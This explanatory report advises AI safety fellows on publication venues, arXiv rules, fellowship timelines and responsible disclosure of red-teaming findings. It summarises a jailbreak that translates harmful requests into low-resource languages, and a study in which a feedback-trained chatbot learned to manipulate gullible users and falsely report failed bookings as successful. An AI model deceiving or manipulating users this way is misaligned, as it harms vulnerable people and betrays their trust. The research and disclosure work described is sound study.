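Until 31 October 2025, an author could usually post a computer science position paper on arXiv while waiting for a conference. Under the rule in *Attention Authors* (2025), a review article or position paper must now first be "accepted at a journal or a conference and complete successful peer review". According to a sentence from the announcement quoted in a Hacker News discussion (dw64, 2025), review at a conference workshop is generally not enough.

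According to its announcement, arXiv made this change because it was receiving hundreds of review articles a month, which language models had made easy to produce. Many were little more than annotated bibliographies. Authors now have to supply proof of peer review, and arXiv will probably reject a paper without it. arXiv describes this as stricter enforcement, since it never officially accepted either type of paper and its moderators had let some in at their discretion.

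According to The Decoder, arXiv's rule does not affect ordinary research papers, including those about the social effects of technology. Wang's experiment would therefore face no new obstacle, and a survey that reports original data should be safe too. 404 Media corrected its first report, which had given the impression that arXiv no longer took computer science papers still under peer review. A position paper accepted only by SoLaR or the Pluralistic Alignment Workshop would normally not meet the rule's requirements. Policy analysis is a less clear case, and the author has to persuade a moderator that it is research. Choosing a category outside computer science does not reliably avoid the rule, because moderators can move a paper to the category they think fits.

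Researchers can still make a workshop position paper public in several ways. Both workshops post accepted papers on their websites, where readers can find and cite them. Some universities also host such preprints. The Stanford Digital Repository, for example, invites Stanford authors to post them and immediately receive a DOI, a permanent identifier. Many fellows have no university affiliation and can't use a service like that, but they can publish on a personal site or a research forum.

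To get the paper onto arXiv, they would usually need to have it accepted by a journal, a conference such as FAccT or AIES, or one of the position-paper tracks. A fellow who presented an argument in Seoul in July 2026 and chose ICML's track next would have to wait for its 2027 round, while a fellow with experimental results could have posted them before the workshop began. A fellowship that expects a preprint at the end therefore has good reason to settle early whether a project will produce evidence or only an argument.

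### Whether the mix brings the two communities closer

SoLaR's organisers clearly tried to balance the programme. In 2023 they invited Deborah Raji to speak on evaluating real-world harms and the economist Anton Korinek on economic disruption, along with Andy Zou on jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and Owain Evans on how models reason. In 2025 Yulia Tsvetkov spoke about AI agents in health care, and David Duvenaud spoke about institutions and states seeking power after artificial general intelligence arrives. People from either community would have heard talks they might not have chosen.

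The papers are less varied than the speakers. About ten of the 60 papers in 2023 concern social bias or stereotypes, and about as many examine how models work internally. Most would have fitted into a specialised workshop on one subject or the other.

The best paper is an exception. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach translated harmful requests that GPT-4 would normally refuse into languages with little training data. GPT-4 gave usable answers to 79% of them, about the same rate as the best jailbreaks of the time. Researchers in AI ethics had long complained that language technology serves speakers of these languages badly. The paper shows that this neglect also creates a security problem for everyone, since anybody can use a public translation tool. They could have written it without SoLaR, but the workshop gave it an audience that included both ethics and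 security researchers.

SoLaR's separate reviewer pools make this kind of exchange less likely during review. They protect philosophers from unsympathetic engineers, but neither group has to convince the other to get a paper accepted. Any exchange between them has to happen at the posters and in the breaks.

The Pluralistic Alignment Workshop's organisers listed AI safety first among the fields they wanted to bring together, ahead of political philosophy, social science and human-computer interaction. But all nine organisers in 2026 were at universities, and the speakers and panellists came from universities, Microsoft Research Asia, Google and Google DeepMind. Nobody was listed under a dedicated safety organisation, unlike on the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop's 2025 committee. Affiliation is a crude measure, since academics such as Atoosa Kasirzadeh, one of the speakers, also write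 about catastrophic risks from AI. Still, a fellow who went to Seoul hoping to meet future employers from safety organisations would have done better at the interpretability workshop.

Mainstream academics have taken up the subject too. Two workshops on pluralism joined the 2026 programmes of natural language processing conferences, PANDORA at EMNLP in Budapest and PlurVA-LLM at AACL in Zhuhai. PANDORA's organisers treat disagreement between annotators as a sign of real differences in culture and experience, not merely as noise. PlurVA-LLM's organisers complain in their call for papers (ACL, 2026) that existing work has concentrated on "generic safety" or a single core value. They use the word "alignment", as the safety community does, but define their work partly as what that community has left out. A safety fellow could reasonably submit there, and the 15 August deadline suited a summer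 project, but an author who wants to submit the same work to a main conference later should first check whether the workshop is archival.

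## Workshops on red teaming and the security of AI agents

Red teaming means testing a system by trying to make it fail or misbehave. The best paper at the first SoLaR workshop was a red-teaming study, and a year later NeurIPS hosted a workshop on the subject. Red teaming suits short projects because one person with access to a model can start testing on the first day. But developers keep changing their models, so a finding can go out of date before its author presents it.

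### Red Teaming GenAI

In *Red Teaming GenAI*, Cherepanova, Li and colleagues asked how researchers can identify a new system's risks before it causes harm. Their workshop, held in Vancouver on 15 December 2024, covered security flaws, harmful or discriminatory outputs, privacy breaches and copyright violations. The organisers also worried that safety benchmarks become outdated as developers tailor their models to them.

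Authors submitted papers of four to nine pages, with unlimited supplementary material, for double-blind review. The workshop had no separate track for short papers, so four-page papers competed with nine-page ones. The programme lists 38 posters, six of which also had ten-minute talks. Nine of the 38 papers had only one or two authors.

In one of the talks, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues reported that they had failed to find image-based attacks that carried over from one vision-language model to another. A fellow whose attack works on only one model may have a similar negative result to report, provided they tested it thoroughly on the others.

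Bullwinkel and colleagues (2024), the largest team with twenty authors, drew general lessons from their testing in *Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, including that red teaming is different from safety benchmarking and that automation can help testers cover more risks. No one could test 100 products in ten weeks, but general lessons like these would still hold after an update to one product, which could easily invalidate a paper about a single flaw.

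### Agents in the Wild

Only one of the 38 titles in 2024 mentioned agents. An AI agent is a system that uses a language model to take actions, not just write answers. ICML's *The Second Workshop on Agents in the Wild* gives the example of OpenAI's Operator, which can book a trip through a web browser. When an agent fails, it may already have taken an irreversible action.

In *Agents in the Wild*, Song, Wang and colleagues described their workshop as the first venue dedicated to the safety and security of AI agents. The first edition, at ICLR in Rio de Janeiro, drew 235 submissions. It was held on 26 April 2026, according to ICLR's programme entry for its panel, *The Future of Safe and Secure Agents* (2026). The second edition followed at ICML in July, and NeurIPS scheduled the third for December in Sydney.

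| | ICLR, Rio de Janeiro | ICML, Seoul | NeurIPS, Sydney |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call for papers | 11 January | 10 April | After 10 August, when NeurIPS listed its workshops, or shortly before |
| Paper deadline | 5 February | 1 May | 29 August, the date NeurIPS suggested |
| Workshop | 26 April | 10 or 11 July | 11 or 12 December |
| Wait from deadline to workshop | 11 weeks | 10 weeks | 15 weeks |

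The series therefore offered three deadlines in less than seven months. A fellow who began a ten-week project on 9 February would have finished on 17 April, two weeks before the second deadline. One who began on 8 June would have finished two weeks before the third. Missing a deadline meant waiting 12 or 17 weeks for the next one, compared with about a year for an annual workshop. Authors whose papers were rejected on 1 March had two months to improve them for Seoul.

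No one could have relied on these dates in advance, because the organisers had to apply to each conference separately and be accepted. The Seoul organisers learned of their acceptance on 1 April and published the call nine days later, three weeks before the deadline.

Both calls for Agents in the Wild had a four-page track for short papers, open to the same kinds of modest contribution that ICLR recommends to all its workshops. For the first edition, ICLR would earmark short-paper authors for possible funding, but they had to apply separately for financial assistance (Agents in the Wild, 2026). Decisions for the second edition were due by 15 May, two weeks after the deadline (Agents in the Wild, 2026). Both editions were non-archival and accepted submissions that were under review elsewhere.

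ICML also hosted a workshop on how agents fail. FAGEN's *Failure Modes in Agentic AI* (2026) invited papers of up to eight pages and welcomed careful negative results. The deadline was 11 May, a week later than the date on an earlier page for the workshop, FMAI's *Submissions* (2026). An author who just missed the deadline for Agents in the Wild could have submitted to this workshop instead.

### Why a finding expires

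A developer can fix a flaw soon after learning of it, or replace the model for other reasons. According to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), the success rate of one attack on OpenAI's GPT models fell to about 5% after the attack was released, probably because of safety patches. Anyone still writing a paper about the attack would have had to describe its earlier success rate as a past result.

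Findings may not carry over between models even when nobody has patched anything. In *Securing Agents in the Wild*, a talk at the first edition, Jain described hand-made attacks as labour-intensive and "brittle across models". *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that a jailbreak that worked on one model might fail even on another from a separate training run on the same data recipe. The paper suggests that a new run may need its own red teaming, and that researchers should compare results across several runs where these exist.

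An author who met the 29 August date will have waited fifteen weeks to present in Sydney. A preprint usually reaches readers within days, and a direct report reaches the developer as soon as the author sends it, although a fix may take much longer. A workshop is therefore a poor way to warn people. Its advantage is that other researchers review the work and discuss it with the author, who can still post a preprint while waiting.

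An archival workshop isn't any faster. The *19th ACM Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Security* (AISec, 2026) set a deadline of 24 July and met on 15 November, sixteen weeks later. A main conference can take much longer if the first submission fails or the authors delay it. *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) was first posted in February 2025 and appeared at ICML seventeen months later. It was still worth presenting because it concerned the whole field of attacks and defences, not a particular model.

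### What the rules ask of authors

Red teamers also have to decide when to report a finding to the developer, how much of it to publish, and how to support a result that others may be unable to repeat. The workshops' calls for papers offer little guidance on these decisions, so most of it comes from the conferences. NeurIPS has a Code of Ethics, and ICML's *Research Ethics* is a shorter adaptation of it.

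| | Telling the developer | Leaving out dangerous details | Results from a model that has changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS Code of Ethics | Follow the system owner's disclosure procedures | Release high-risk models with safeguards | No specific rule, but authors must provide enough information to reproduce results |
| ICML | No explicit duty | Discuss risks and, where feasible, propose mitigations | No rule |
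| Agents in the Wild, first two editions | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| FAGEN | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | No rule, but the organisers ask for reproducible failures |

ICML's only example under "Privacy and Security" concerns personal data, but ICML refers authors to the NeurIPS code for a fuller discussion, which includes advice on disclosure. A fellow submitting to either of the first two editions of Agents in the Wild could have read the whole call without learning that there was anyone to notify.

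### Telling the developer first

An author who wants to report a flaw may not know where to send it. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Many of the researchers they spoke to were unaware of existing channels, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Developers often have two or three addresses for different kinds of report. Google defines four categories of prompt attack, but its vulnerability programme accepts reports of only three.

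The forms vary greatly too. One has seven fields and another has 53. Three of the 12 systems allow anonymous reports, and nine allow public disclosure, so an author who plans to publish should check the terms before sending anything.

If the flaw affects models from several companies, the author usually has to report it to each one. With agents, the fault may also lie in the product built around the model, and a different company often makes that product. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors. In response, they built FLARE-AI, which lets a researcher send one form to several recipients. The form has only six required fields, and a fellow could probably complete them in an afternoon.

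The best time to report a flaw to the developer is before submitting the paper. The organisers of the first Agents in the Wild workshop publicly invited researchers to apply as reviewers and did not require previous experience. An author who waits for acceptance before reporting has shown the flaw to strangers, who may be trustworthy, before the developer knows about it.

Reporting early also makes the slow workshop timetable useful, since the developer can work on a fix during the review. The author should include the expected publication date in the report. According to Longpre and colleagues, recipients consider plans for public disclosure critical when deciding which reports to handle first, yet only two of the 12 forms include a question about them.

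That date can be hard to give. Agents in the Wild makes accepted papers public, but its first two calls for papers include neither a publication date nor an option to delay publication. The USENIX Security Symposium, a large conference, lets authors request an embargo on all or part of a paper. In 2026 it withheld embargoed papers until the symposium opened on 12 August. An author at a machine learning workshop who needs more time would have to ask the organisers for a delay or withdraw the paper.

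Reporting can also involve legal risks. Some red teaming may breach terms of use, and ICML's reviewers can flag a paper over its compliance with them. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends that organisations offer "safe harbor" from penalties for responsible testing to researchers who follow good-faith rules. It also recommends standard report templates and centres that pass reports to everyone affected. Until such protection is common, a fellow should ask a mentor to check the terms before testing a commercial product.

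Longpre and colleagues warn that possessing or submitting child sexual abuse material may be illegal even for someone documenting a model's failure. Only one of the 12 systems had guidance on this. A researcher who might come across such material needs legal advice before starting the project.

### Deciding what to leave out

Details that let a reviewer check an attack can also let someone else use it. Under the NeurIPS code, authors should both release research responsibly and provide enough information to reproduce it, but the code gives no procedure for cases where these aims conflict. FAGEN's organisers ask for "the smallest setup that breaks the agent the same way every time", which is good scientific practice but would also be useful to an attacker.

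The study of identically trained models shows how to limit a release while keeping it useful. The release includes the code, the model weights and the judgement on each response, but not the responses themselves. It identifies each prompt by source and number instead of printing it. All the prompts came from published collections, so other researchers could look them up.

This approach works less well when the discovery is the prompt itself. An author can report the type of failure, how often it occurred and which models it affected while keeping the exact inputs private, but reviewers may then reasonably doubt the result. For a four-page workshop paper, it is often better to choose a question that published tests can answer, such as how two defences compare.

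Security venues have more developed rules. According to Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity research is getting new ethics rules*, ethics analysis is becoming a core part of security peer review. AISec encourages authors to discuss the ethics of their work and requires them to share any benchmark they propose when they submit. For its main conference, USENIX rejects conditionally accepted papers if the authors don't openly share their materials and have no "satisfactory reason". A committee then checks that the promised materials are available. Machine learning workshops would struggle to do the same with two weeks for reviews, but they could at least ask authors to explain what they withheld.

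### Results that reviewers cannot reproduce

Rando and colleagues complain that companies silently update many influential closed models, so researchers may not know which version they are testing. They may also be testing a system that includes filters on the model's inputs and outputs. If a reviewer repeats the experiment a month later and gets a different result, the original could have been wrong, or the company could have changed the model or its filters.

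Authors can reduce the doubt by recording the exact model version, the test dates and how they accessed the model. Developers need similar details. Longpre and colleagues note that the same model may behave differently on a website, through a programming interface or inside another company's product, yet most reporting forms collect only its name. Saved responses also help, although they can't show whether the flaw still exists.

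Open-weight models avoid most of this problem because a researcher can keep a fixed copy. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* reports that the remaining randomness in its locally run tests came from the hardware and was usually negligible. But results on open models may not apply to the commercial systems that most people use. In a ten-week project, a sensible compromise is to run the main experiment on two or three open models and add a test of a closed one, with the date recorded. If the company then updates its model, only that added test is affected, and the main finding still stands.

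Another option is to study why a type of attack works. The organisers of *Foundations of Language Model Security*, a NeurIPS workshop in Paris in December 2026, want to move away from the "cat-and-mouse game" of attacks and defences, and ask for reproducible evaluation methods that apply more widely. A 2025 workshop of the same name at EurIPS in Copenhagen scheduled a 45-minute guided discussion in each of its four blocks. Explaining why an attack works in ten weeks is harder than finding an example of a failure, but a fellow with a plausible explanation can test it again on the next model.

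## MATS: a ten-to-twelve-week project set against the conference calendar

Whether a fellow can submit to any of these workshops depends a good deal on when the fellowship starts. MATS, the programme behind the activation-oracle paper, moved to three cohorts a year in 2026. Its summer fellows finished about a week before the NeurIPS workshop deadlines, while its winter fellows finished four weeks before the ICML workshop deadlines.

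### How the fellowship works

The main phase of MATS is ten to twelve weeks of full-time research, mostly in Berkeley and otherwise in London. MATS had about 90 fellows and 40 mentors in summer 2024 and planned for 120 fellows and 100 mentors in summer 2026. Fellows join a stream, a group working on one research agenda under one or more mentors. They meet their mentor for at least an hour a week, and most also see a research manager, a staff member who tracks the project and can help with a conference submission. For autumn 2026, MATS offered each fellow a stipend of $5,000 a month and another $8,000 a month for computing.

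Fellows hand in a research plan partway through and present a poster at a closing symposium. They don't have to write a paper, but the project "may result in a paper submission or blog post", according to MATS's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

After the main phase, fellows can apply for a funded extension of six to twelve months, which usually starts about two weeks later. About 75% of fellows continue, so for most of them the ten or twelve weeks are the start of a longer project. MATS (2026) estimates that the extension makes up roughly 60% of all the time fellows spend in the programme. MATS decides who continues based on the mentor's endorsement and a blind review of the plan and poster, and a workshop acceptance generally comes too late to affect the decision.

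Most streams settle the research question quickly. In the stream run by Anthropic, researchers pitch projects at the start, fellows spend about a week trying some out, and project assignments begin in week two. The mentors of a stream on cybersecurity benchmarks assign the direction. Neel Nanda's stream allows more time before the main phase. Ha (2025), in *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!*, announced a five-week online exploration phase in February and March for about 32 candidates, about eight of whom would go on to the main phase in June.

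### The gap between main and workshop deadlines

ICLR and NeurIPS publish their main deadlines in their lists of meeting dates, and ICML publishes its main deadlines in its call for papers. The workshop dates below are those suggested to organisers by ICLR, ICML, and Zamzmi and colleagues.

| | Main paper due | Suggested workshop date | Days between | Workshop decisions due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
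| ICLR 2026 | 24 September 2025 | 30 January 2026 | 128 | 1 March |
| ICML 2026 | 28 January 2026 | 24 April 2026 | 86 | 15 May |
| NeurIPS 2026 | 6 May 2026 | 29 August 2026 | 115 | 29 September |

At each conference, the gap between the main deadline and the workshop deadline is longer than a twelve-week fellowship, though at ICML by only two days. Someone who started a project the day after the main deadline could complete the fellowship and still submit to that conference's workshops.

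MATS cohorts don't start on those dates, so the time left at the end varies a lot. The winter dates below were tentative when MATS published them. The summer dates are for Nanda's stream, the autumn dates come from MATS, and the last deadline comes from the ICLR 2027 call.

| Cohort | Main phase | Next suggested workshop date | Days after the main phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2026 | 5 January–27 March | ICML, 24 April | 28 |
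| Summer 2026 | 1 June–21 August | NeurIPS, 29 August | 8 |
| Autumn 2026 | 28 September–4 December | ICLR, 1 February 2027 | 59 |

The autumn cohort lasted only ten weeks, but its fellows have more than eight weeks afterwards to finish a paper, if they can keep working on it. Winter fellows may have less time to finish in 2027. MATS lists that cohort's dates as 19 January to 10 April in its *Frequently asked questions*, so a workshop date of 24 April would leave two weeks instead of four. The summer schedule barely changes, as MATS has set the 2027 cohort for 1 June to 20 August.

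Many workshops set deadlines later than the date the conference suggests. NeurIPS suggested 30 August for its 2024 workshops, but SoLaR took papers until 14 September, and a workshop on safe generative AI gave a tentative deadline of 2 October. At ICLR 2026, the Latent & Implicit Thinking workshop first set its deadline for 5 February, then extended it by three days. The deadline for the Workshop on Time Series in the Age of Large Models (TSALM) was 14 February, 15 days after the suggested date.

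An extra two weeks would nearly triple the time a summer fellow has after the programme ends, but fellows can't safely count on much more than that at NeurIPS. In 2024 the conference told organisers to notify authors by 30 September, yet SoLaR scheduled its decisions for 9 October, so the rule was evidently not strict. Zamzmi and colleagues write that the 2026 date, 29 September, cannot move under any circumstances. Since reviewers need at least two weeks, the latest practical submission deadline is about mid-September.

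### A summer and a winter project, week by week

One plausible way to divide the twelve weeks is two for choosing a question, eight for experiments and two for writing:

| Week | Work | Summer 2026 | Winter 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Choose the question, run quick trials | 1–12 June | 5–16 January |
| 3–4 | First full experiment, research plan | 15–26 June | 19–30 January |
| 5–8 | Main experiments | 29 June–24 July | 2–27 February |
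| 9–10 | Baselines, repeat runs, figures | 27 July–7 August | 2–13 March |
| 11–12 | Draft the paper, make the poster | 10–21 August | 16–27 March |
| Afterwards | Revise and submit | By 29 August | By 24 April |
| Afterwards | Receive the workshop's decision | By 29 September | By 15 May |

The summer schedule works, but it has almost no slack. NeurIPS was due to tell organisers on 11 July which workshops it had accepted. That is the end of week six, and the fellow should be halfway through the main experiments by then. If those experiments run two weeks late, the fellow has to give up either the repeat runs or most of the writing time. The last eight days of the schedule also fall after the cohort has finished, when collaborators may be travelling or starting other jobs.

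The schedule was even tighter in 2025, when MATS held its summer symposium on 22 August, the same day as the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop's deadline. An interpretability fellow submitting to the workshop had a poster and a paper due that day, after ten weeks of work. ICLR's main deadline was 33 days later.

Two deadlines come very early for winter fellows. The table below shows the number of full weeks between the first day of the programme and each deadline, and how many are left for experiments after two weeks of choosing a project and two of writing.

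| Cohort | Deadline | Full weeks from day one | Left for experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | ICML main conference, 28 January | 3 | None |
| Winter | ICLR workshops, 30 January | 3 | None |
| Winter | ICML workshops, 24 April | 15 | 11 |
| Winter | NeurIPS main conference, 6 May | 17 | 13 |
| Summer | NeurIPS workshops, 29 August | 12 | 8 |

The January deadlines are too early for a winter fellow unless the project began before the fellowship. The April and May figures assume that the fellow keeps working after 27 March. Two weeks is optimistic for writing a full NeurIPS paper, but a fellow who stopped all experiments on the last day of the programme would still have four weeks to write four pages, which is comfortable.

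Workshop decisions at ICML were due on 15 May, nine days after the main NeurIPS deadline, so a winter fellow couldn't use the workshop's reviews to improve a NeurIPS submission. The interpretability workshop's deadline was 8 May, two days after NeurIPS's, so a fellow could finish the NeurIPS paper first and then submit it to the workshop, either shortened or as it stood.

### The user-feedback project

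One project from the Summer 2024 cohort began in the ten-week main phase and led to a paper at a main conference. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when a developer trains a chatbot on its users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are free, unlike those from paid annotators. But users may reward answers that are pleasant and harmful, and training then makes such answers more common.

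The team started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. Other language models simulated the users. In each round, the chatbot held many short conversations, the simulated users rated them, and the team trained the chatbot on the best- and worst-rated ones. The next round used the updated chatbot. The training method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, needs only a good or bad label for each conversation, not a comparison between two answers.

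They built four settings, with 128,000 different opening situations between them:

- In therapy-style chats, a user describes a temptation, such as drugs, and wants encouragement.
- In booking chats, the booking tool fails, but the user can't see that it has.
- In advice chats, a user is unsure whether to try something harmful.
- In political chats, a user asks a question that reveals an opinion.

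When every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, the chatbot learned it within a few rounds. It encouraged drug use, told users that failed bookings had succeeded, left out the risks of harmful actions and agreed with extreme political views.

The main result came from a more realistic version of the therapy setting, in which most users gave sensible ratings and only a small share were "gameable", meaning that they would reward harmful encouragement. The chatbot could see some background on each user, and the gameable users came across as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. When only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot still learned to pick them out and give them harmful encouragement, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It did this even without being told outright that these users were gullible.

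To reduce the harmful behaviour, the team mixed ordinary safety data into the training, up to 75% of the total, but this had little effect. Having another model remove harmful conversations before training often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying and instead learned to talk users out of booking. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity often missed the problem, and when 2% of users were gameable, the scores were no different from the original model's.

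Williams and colleagues acknowledge that no real users took part, and argue that repeated rounds with them would have been very expensive and ethically doubtful. They also concede that the advice setting is unrealistic. Their best defence is the 2% result, since it requires only that a few real users would reward such answers. The harmful behaviour also appeared in Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters. Wen and colleagues, whose project MATS lists under the same cohort, did test people. After a model was trained on human feedback, evaluators mistook its wrong answers for correct ones more often, by 24% on a question-answering task and 18% on a programming task.

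Simulated users also made the project possible to finish in a summer, because the team could run new experiments without recruiting participants. The dates of the main phase and the extension come from MATS's *Program Overview*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 June 2024 | Main phase starts |
| 23 August | Main phase ends |
| 9 September | Extension phase starts |
| 14 September | SoLaR deadline |
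| 9 October | SoLaR decisions |
| 25 October | Carroll presents the results in a talk |
| November | Preprint |
| 14 December | SoLaR workshop |
| 2025 | Full paper at ICLR |

SoLaR's later deadline gave the team 22 days after the main phase, instead of the seven they would have had under the date NeurIPS suggested. MATS's *Constantin Weisser*, a profile of one of the fellows, lists two acceptances for the paper. SoLaR's organisers made it a spotlight, and Pan, Lee and colleagues chose it for a talk at Towards Safe & Trustworthy Agents, another NeurIPS workshop.

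The claims became more careful between the workshop and the conference. In the abstract of the SoLaR version, *Targeted Manipulation and Deception Emerge in LLMs Trained on User Feedback*, the team wrote that training on user feedback "reliably leads to" manipulation in practical settings, and did not mention that the users were simulated. The abstract of the November preprint mentions this, limits the findings to "our settings", and adds the 2% figure and the failure of further safety training. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) kept that framing at ICLR. SoLaR's reviewers may have prompted the change, or the team may have had more time to think.

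This was not a typical fellow's summer. Weisser already had a doctorate in applying machine learning to particle physics, and MATS's *Marcus Williams* describes Williams as a former independent alignment researcher. Their mentor, Micah Carroll, shared first authorship with Williams. Most cohorts will include a few teams like this and many less experienced ones.

### What fellows did with a spring of deadlines

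An earlier MATS extension phase followed a ten-week main phase and ran from 1 April to 25 July 2024. The NeurIPS main deadline fell on 22 May, seven weeks into the extension, and the deadline for the first Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop fell a week later. Henning Bartsch, the main author of MATS's retrospective on the extension, writes that such dates tend to be important milestones and shape how fellows approach their work.

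Almost all the fellows had stayed on to continue their research. They felt that ten weeks had given them momentum but that they were still far from publishable results. In the extension they finished their experiments and wrote them up, with fewer events and less contact with their mentors. This is fairly strong evidence against expecting a paper from the main phase alone, although many of them may have had a main-conference paper in mind.

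About 75% of the fellows published something, whether a paper, a forum post or just code. The share who passed peer review is less clear, because the retrospective describes 57% once as a share of those who had published and once as a share of the whole cohort. The follow-up reached 18 of the 36 fellows. No whole number out of 18 or 36 rounds to 57%, but 8 out of 14 does, so the figure is more likely a share of those who had published. If so, a little over 40% had a peer-reviewed paper within about five months of the extension. The retrospective does not separate workshops from main conferences.

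Satisfaction was also mixed, with fellows split evenly among falling short of their own goals, meeting them and exceeding them.

### Whether a deadline helps

Fellows in that extension wanted more deadlines, and suggested soft milestones and projects scoped to fit the conference calendar. Bartsch agrees, because fellows tend to concentrate on hands-on tasks and neglect the planning needed to finish a project. They can always run another experiment, and they usually enjoy that more than writing. A fixed date and a page limit give them a reason to stop, and writing four pages for outside readers can help them notice a missing control.

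Some mentors value speed highly too. Arthur Conmy, who leads an interpretability stream, tells applicants that "executing fast on projects is highly important", though Conmy also wants them to know the right next step. A deadline can help fellows keep up the pace but not choose the next experiment.

Other fellows valued time more. Sara Price called the extension "actually the most valuable part of MATS", partly because it left more room to explore independently. Alumni advised later fellows to treat it as a marathon, not a sprint. Mentors in the Anthropic stream also seem to plan for longer projects, since their fellows often get further funding and mentoring after the main phase to complete the project, which usually ends in a paper. A workshop deadline in week twelve or thirteen could distract these fellows from the larger project.

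Researchers in a hurry are also most likely to skimp on the checks that readers would most want to see. The activation-oracle team ran its text-only comparison only once, although the result could have undercut much of the case for the tool. The workshop calendar may have played no part in that, but a fellow with eight days left would be tempted to do the same.

A deadline can also distort the choice of question. Projects that need human participants, long training runs or access to a company's data are hard to finish by August, so a fellow who picks a project to fit the deadline will tend to choose small open models and simulated users. The user-feedback project shows that such a choice can still lead to an important result. But the team also tried conversations of up to ten steps, where some researchers expect manipulation to be worst, and training was too unstable to show much. That problem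 needed a better method, and nobody could count on finding one by the end of the summer.

Workshops give authors useful feedback, but often at a bad time. ICLR's workshops were due to return decisions by 1 March 2026, which left authors 66 days to revise before the NeurIPS main deadline. But a winter fellow who submitted to an ICML workshop in April had to skip NeurIPS to use the reviews.

A workshop is not the quickest way to reach readers either. Carroll (2024) presented the user-feedback results in *Targeted Manipulation & Deception* seven weeks before SoLaR met, and the preprint was out in November. The team also put a post with the same title on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical safety research. Both workshops still accepted the paper, so wanting to reach readers quickly is a weak reason to skip a workshop.

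A sensible fellow would schedule the writing around the deadline and decide around week eight whether there is a result worth writing about. If there isn't, a winter fellow would have to wait about four months, from ICML's April deadline to NeurIPS's in August. A summer fellow who misses the 29 August deadline has to wait 156 days for the ICLR workshop deadline, which is much easier to accept with a place in the extension.

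## LASR Labs and Apart Research: programmes that aim at a paper

LASR Labs and Apart Research treat a paper as the goal, whereas MATS lets its fellows finish with a poster or a blog post. At LASR, a small team works full time on one question for three months in London. Apart runs weekend hackathons around the world and develops the best results over several months. Both publish their acceptance figures mostly in calls for applicants and funding appeals, so it's worth checking what each figure includes.

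### How LASR gets from a question to a paper

London AI Safety Research (LASR) Labs, formerly AI Safety Hub Labs, lasts thirteen weeks. In "week 0" the participants study and criticise a handful of projects and state their preferences. LASR then matches them into teams of three or four, each with an experienced supervisor, often from Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute or a university. The teams spend the other twelve weeks writing and submitting a paper. In its call for the winter 2027 cohort, LASR Labs accepts a preprint, a workshop paper or a conference paper, so a team can meet the requirement without passing peer review.

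Participants have only a week to choose a question, and LASR warns that equally well-executed projects can differ enormously in how much they matter. LASR lines up projects and supervisors beforehand, so participants choose from a list, which had about twelve projects in 2024, according to LASR Labs. This limits their freedom but gives them perhaps two or three more weeks for experiments.

Working in a team matters even more than the quick start. Three people working full time for twelve weeks put in 36 person-weeks, and four put in 48, which is nearly a year of one person's work. A MATS fellow working alone puts in 12 over the same period.

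### What LASR's acceptance figures count

| Cohort | Accepted | Kind of venue |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 of 5 groups | NeurIPS workshops or the ICLR conference, not counted separately |
| 1 July–20 September 2024 | 5 of 5 papers | NeurIPS workshops |
| 10 February–9 May 2025 | 50% of papers | "NeurIPS", with no number of papers and no split |

The 2024 result is the clearest. In its call for summer 2025, LASR Labs lists all five papers, on subjects from secret communication between language models to the geometry of their activations, and says NeurIPS workshops accepted them all. The 2023 figure could refer to four workshop papers and at most one conference paper, or it could include more conference papers.

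The 50% figure comes from LASR Labs' summer 2026 call, which also mentions an oral presentation at NeurIPS 2025. Conferences select a small share of their accepted papers for oral presentation. A recruitment email by Nawab (2026), *Apply to LASR Labs by March 30th!*, combines the two achievements in a way that makes the oral seem to belong to the spring 2025 cohort, but it came from a summer 2024 project.

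LASR counts three main-conference papers at NeurIPS 2025, including the oral, so at most two came from the spring 2025 cohort. If the 50% refers to the main conference, that cohort produced no more than four papers. If it includes workshops, the cohort could have produced more papers, and the result would be less remarkable. The main-conference reading seems more likely, because LASR had already advertised five out of five at workshops and probably wouldn't have replaced that with a lower figure. Even so, two papers out of four is too small a sample to predict how the next cohort will do.

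LASR also reports a best-paper award at an ICML 2025 workshop, without naming the paper or the workshop. The award shows that the workshop's organisers preferred the paper to the others there, but a reader skimming a list of achievements could easily mistake it for an award from the main ICML conference.

### A workshop paper that became an oral

The oral paper began as one of the five workshop papers. In *A Is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) examined sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into interpretable features. They chose a simple task, identifying the first letter of a word, because they knew the right answer for every token and so could check whether a feature that seemed to mean "starts with A" responded to every word starting with A.

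Some features failed to respond in cases where they clearly should have, because a more specific feature responded instead. The team called this "feature absorption". Anyone relying on such a feature to detect something dangerous could miss examples without noticing, since it works well on the rest. Changing the size or sparsity of the autoencoder was not enough to fix the problem.

The team posted a preprint two days after the programme ended in September 2024, and presented the work at a NeurIPS workshop on interpretable AI that December. A year later they gave a talk at the main conference, by which time the paper had six authors instead of five. Their abstract on the conference programme page *Oral 4A Language Model 2* goes further than the workshop abstract. They state that training for sparsity causes absorption whenever the underlying features form a hierarchy, introduce a metric for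 detecting absorption, and report tests on hundreds of autoencoders.

So twelve weeks were enough to find the effect and get it into a workshop, but the team had much longer to develop the main-conference paper. This is good evidence that a workshop paper can lead to a main-conference paper, but weaker evidence that a team can write one in twelve weeks.

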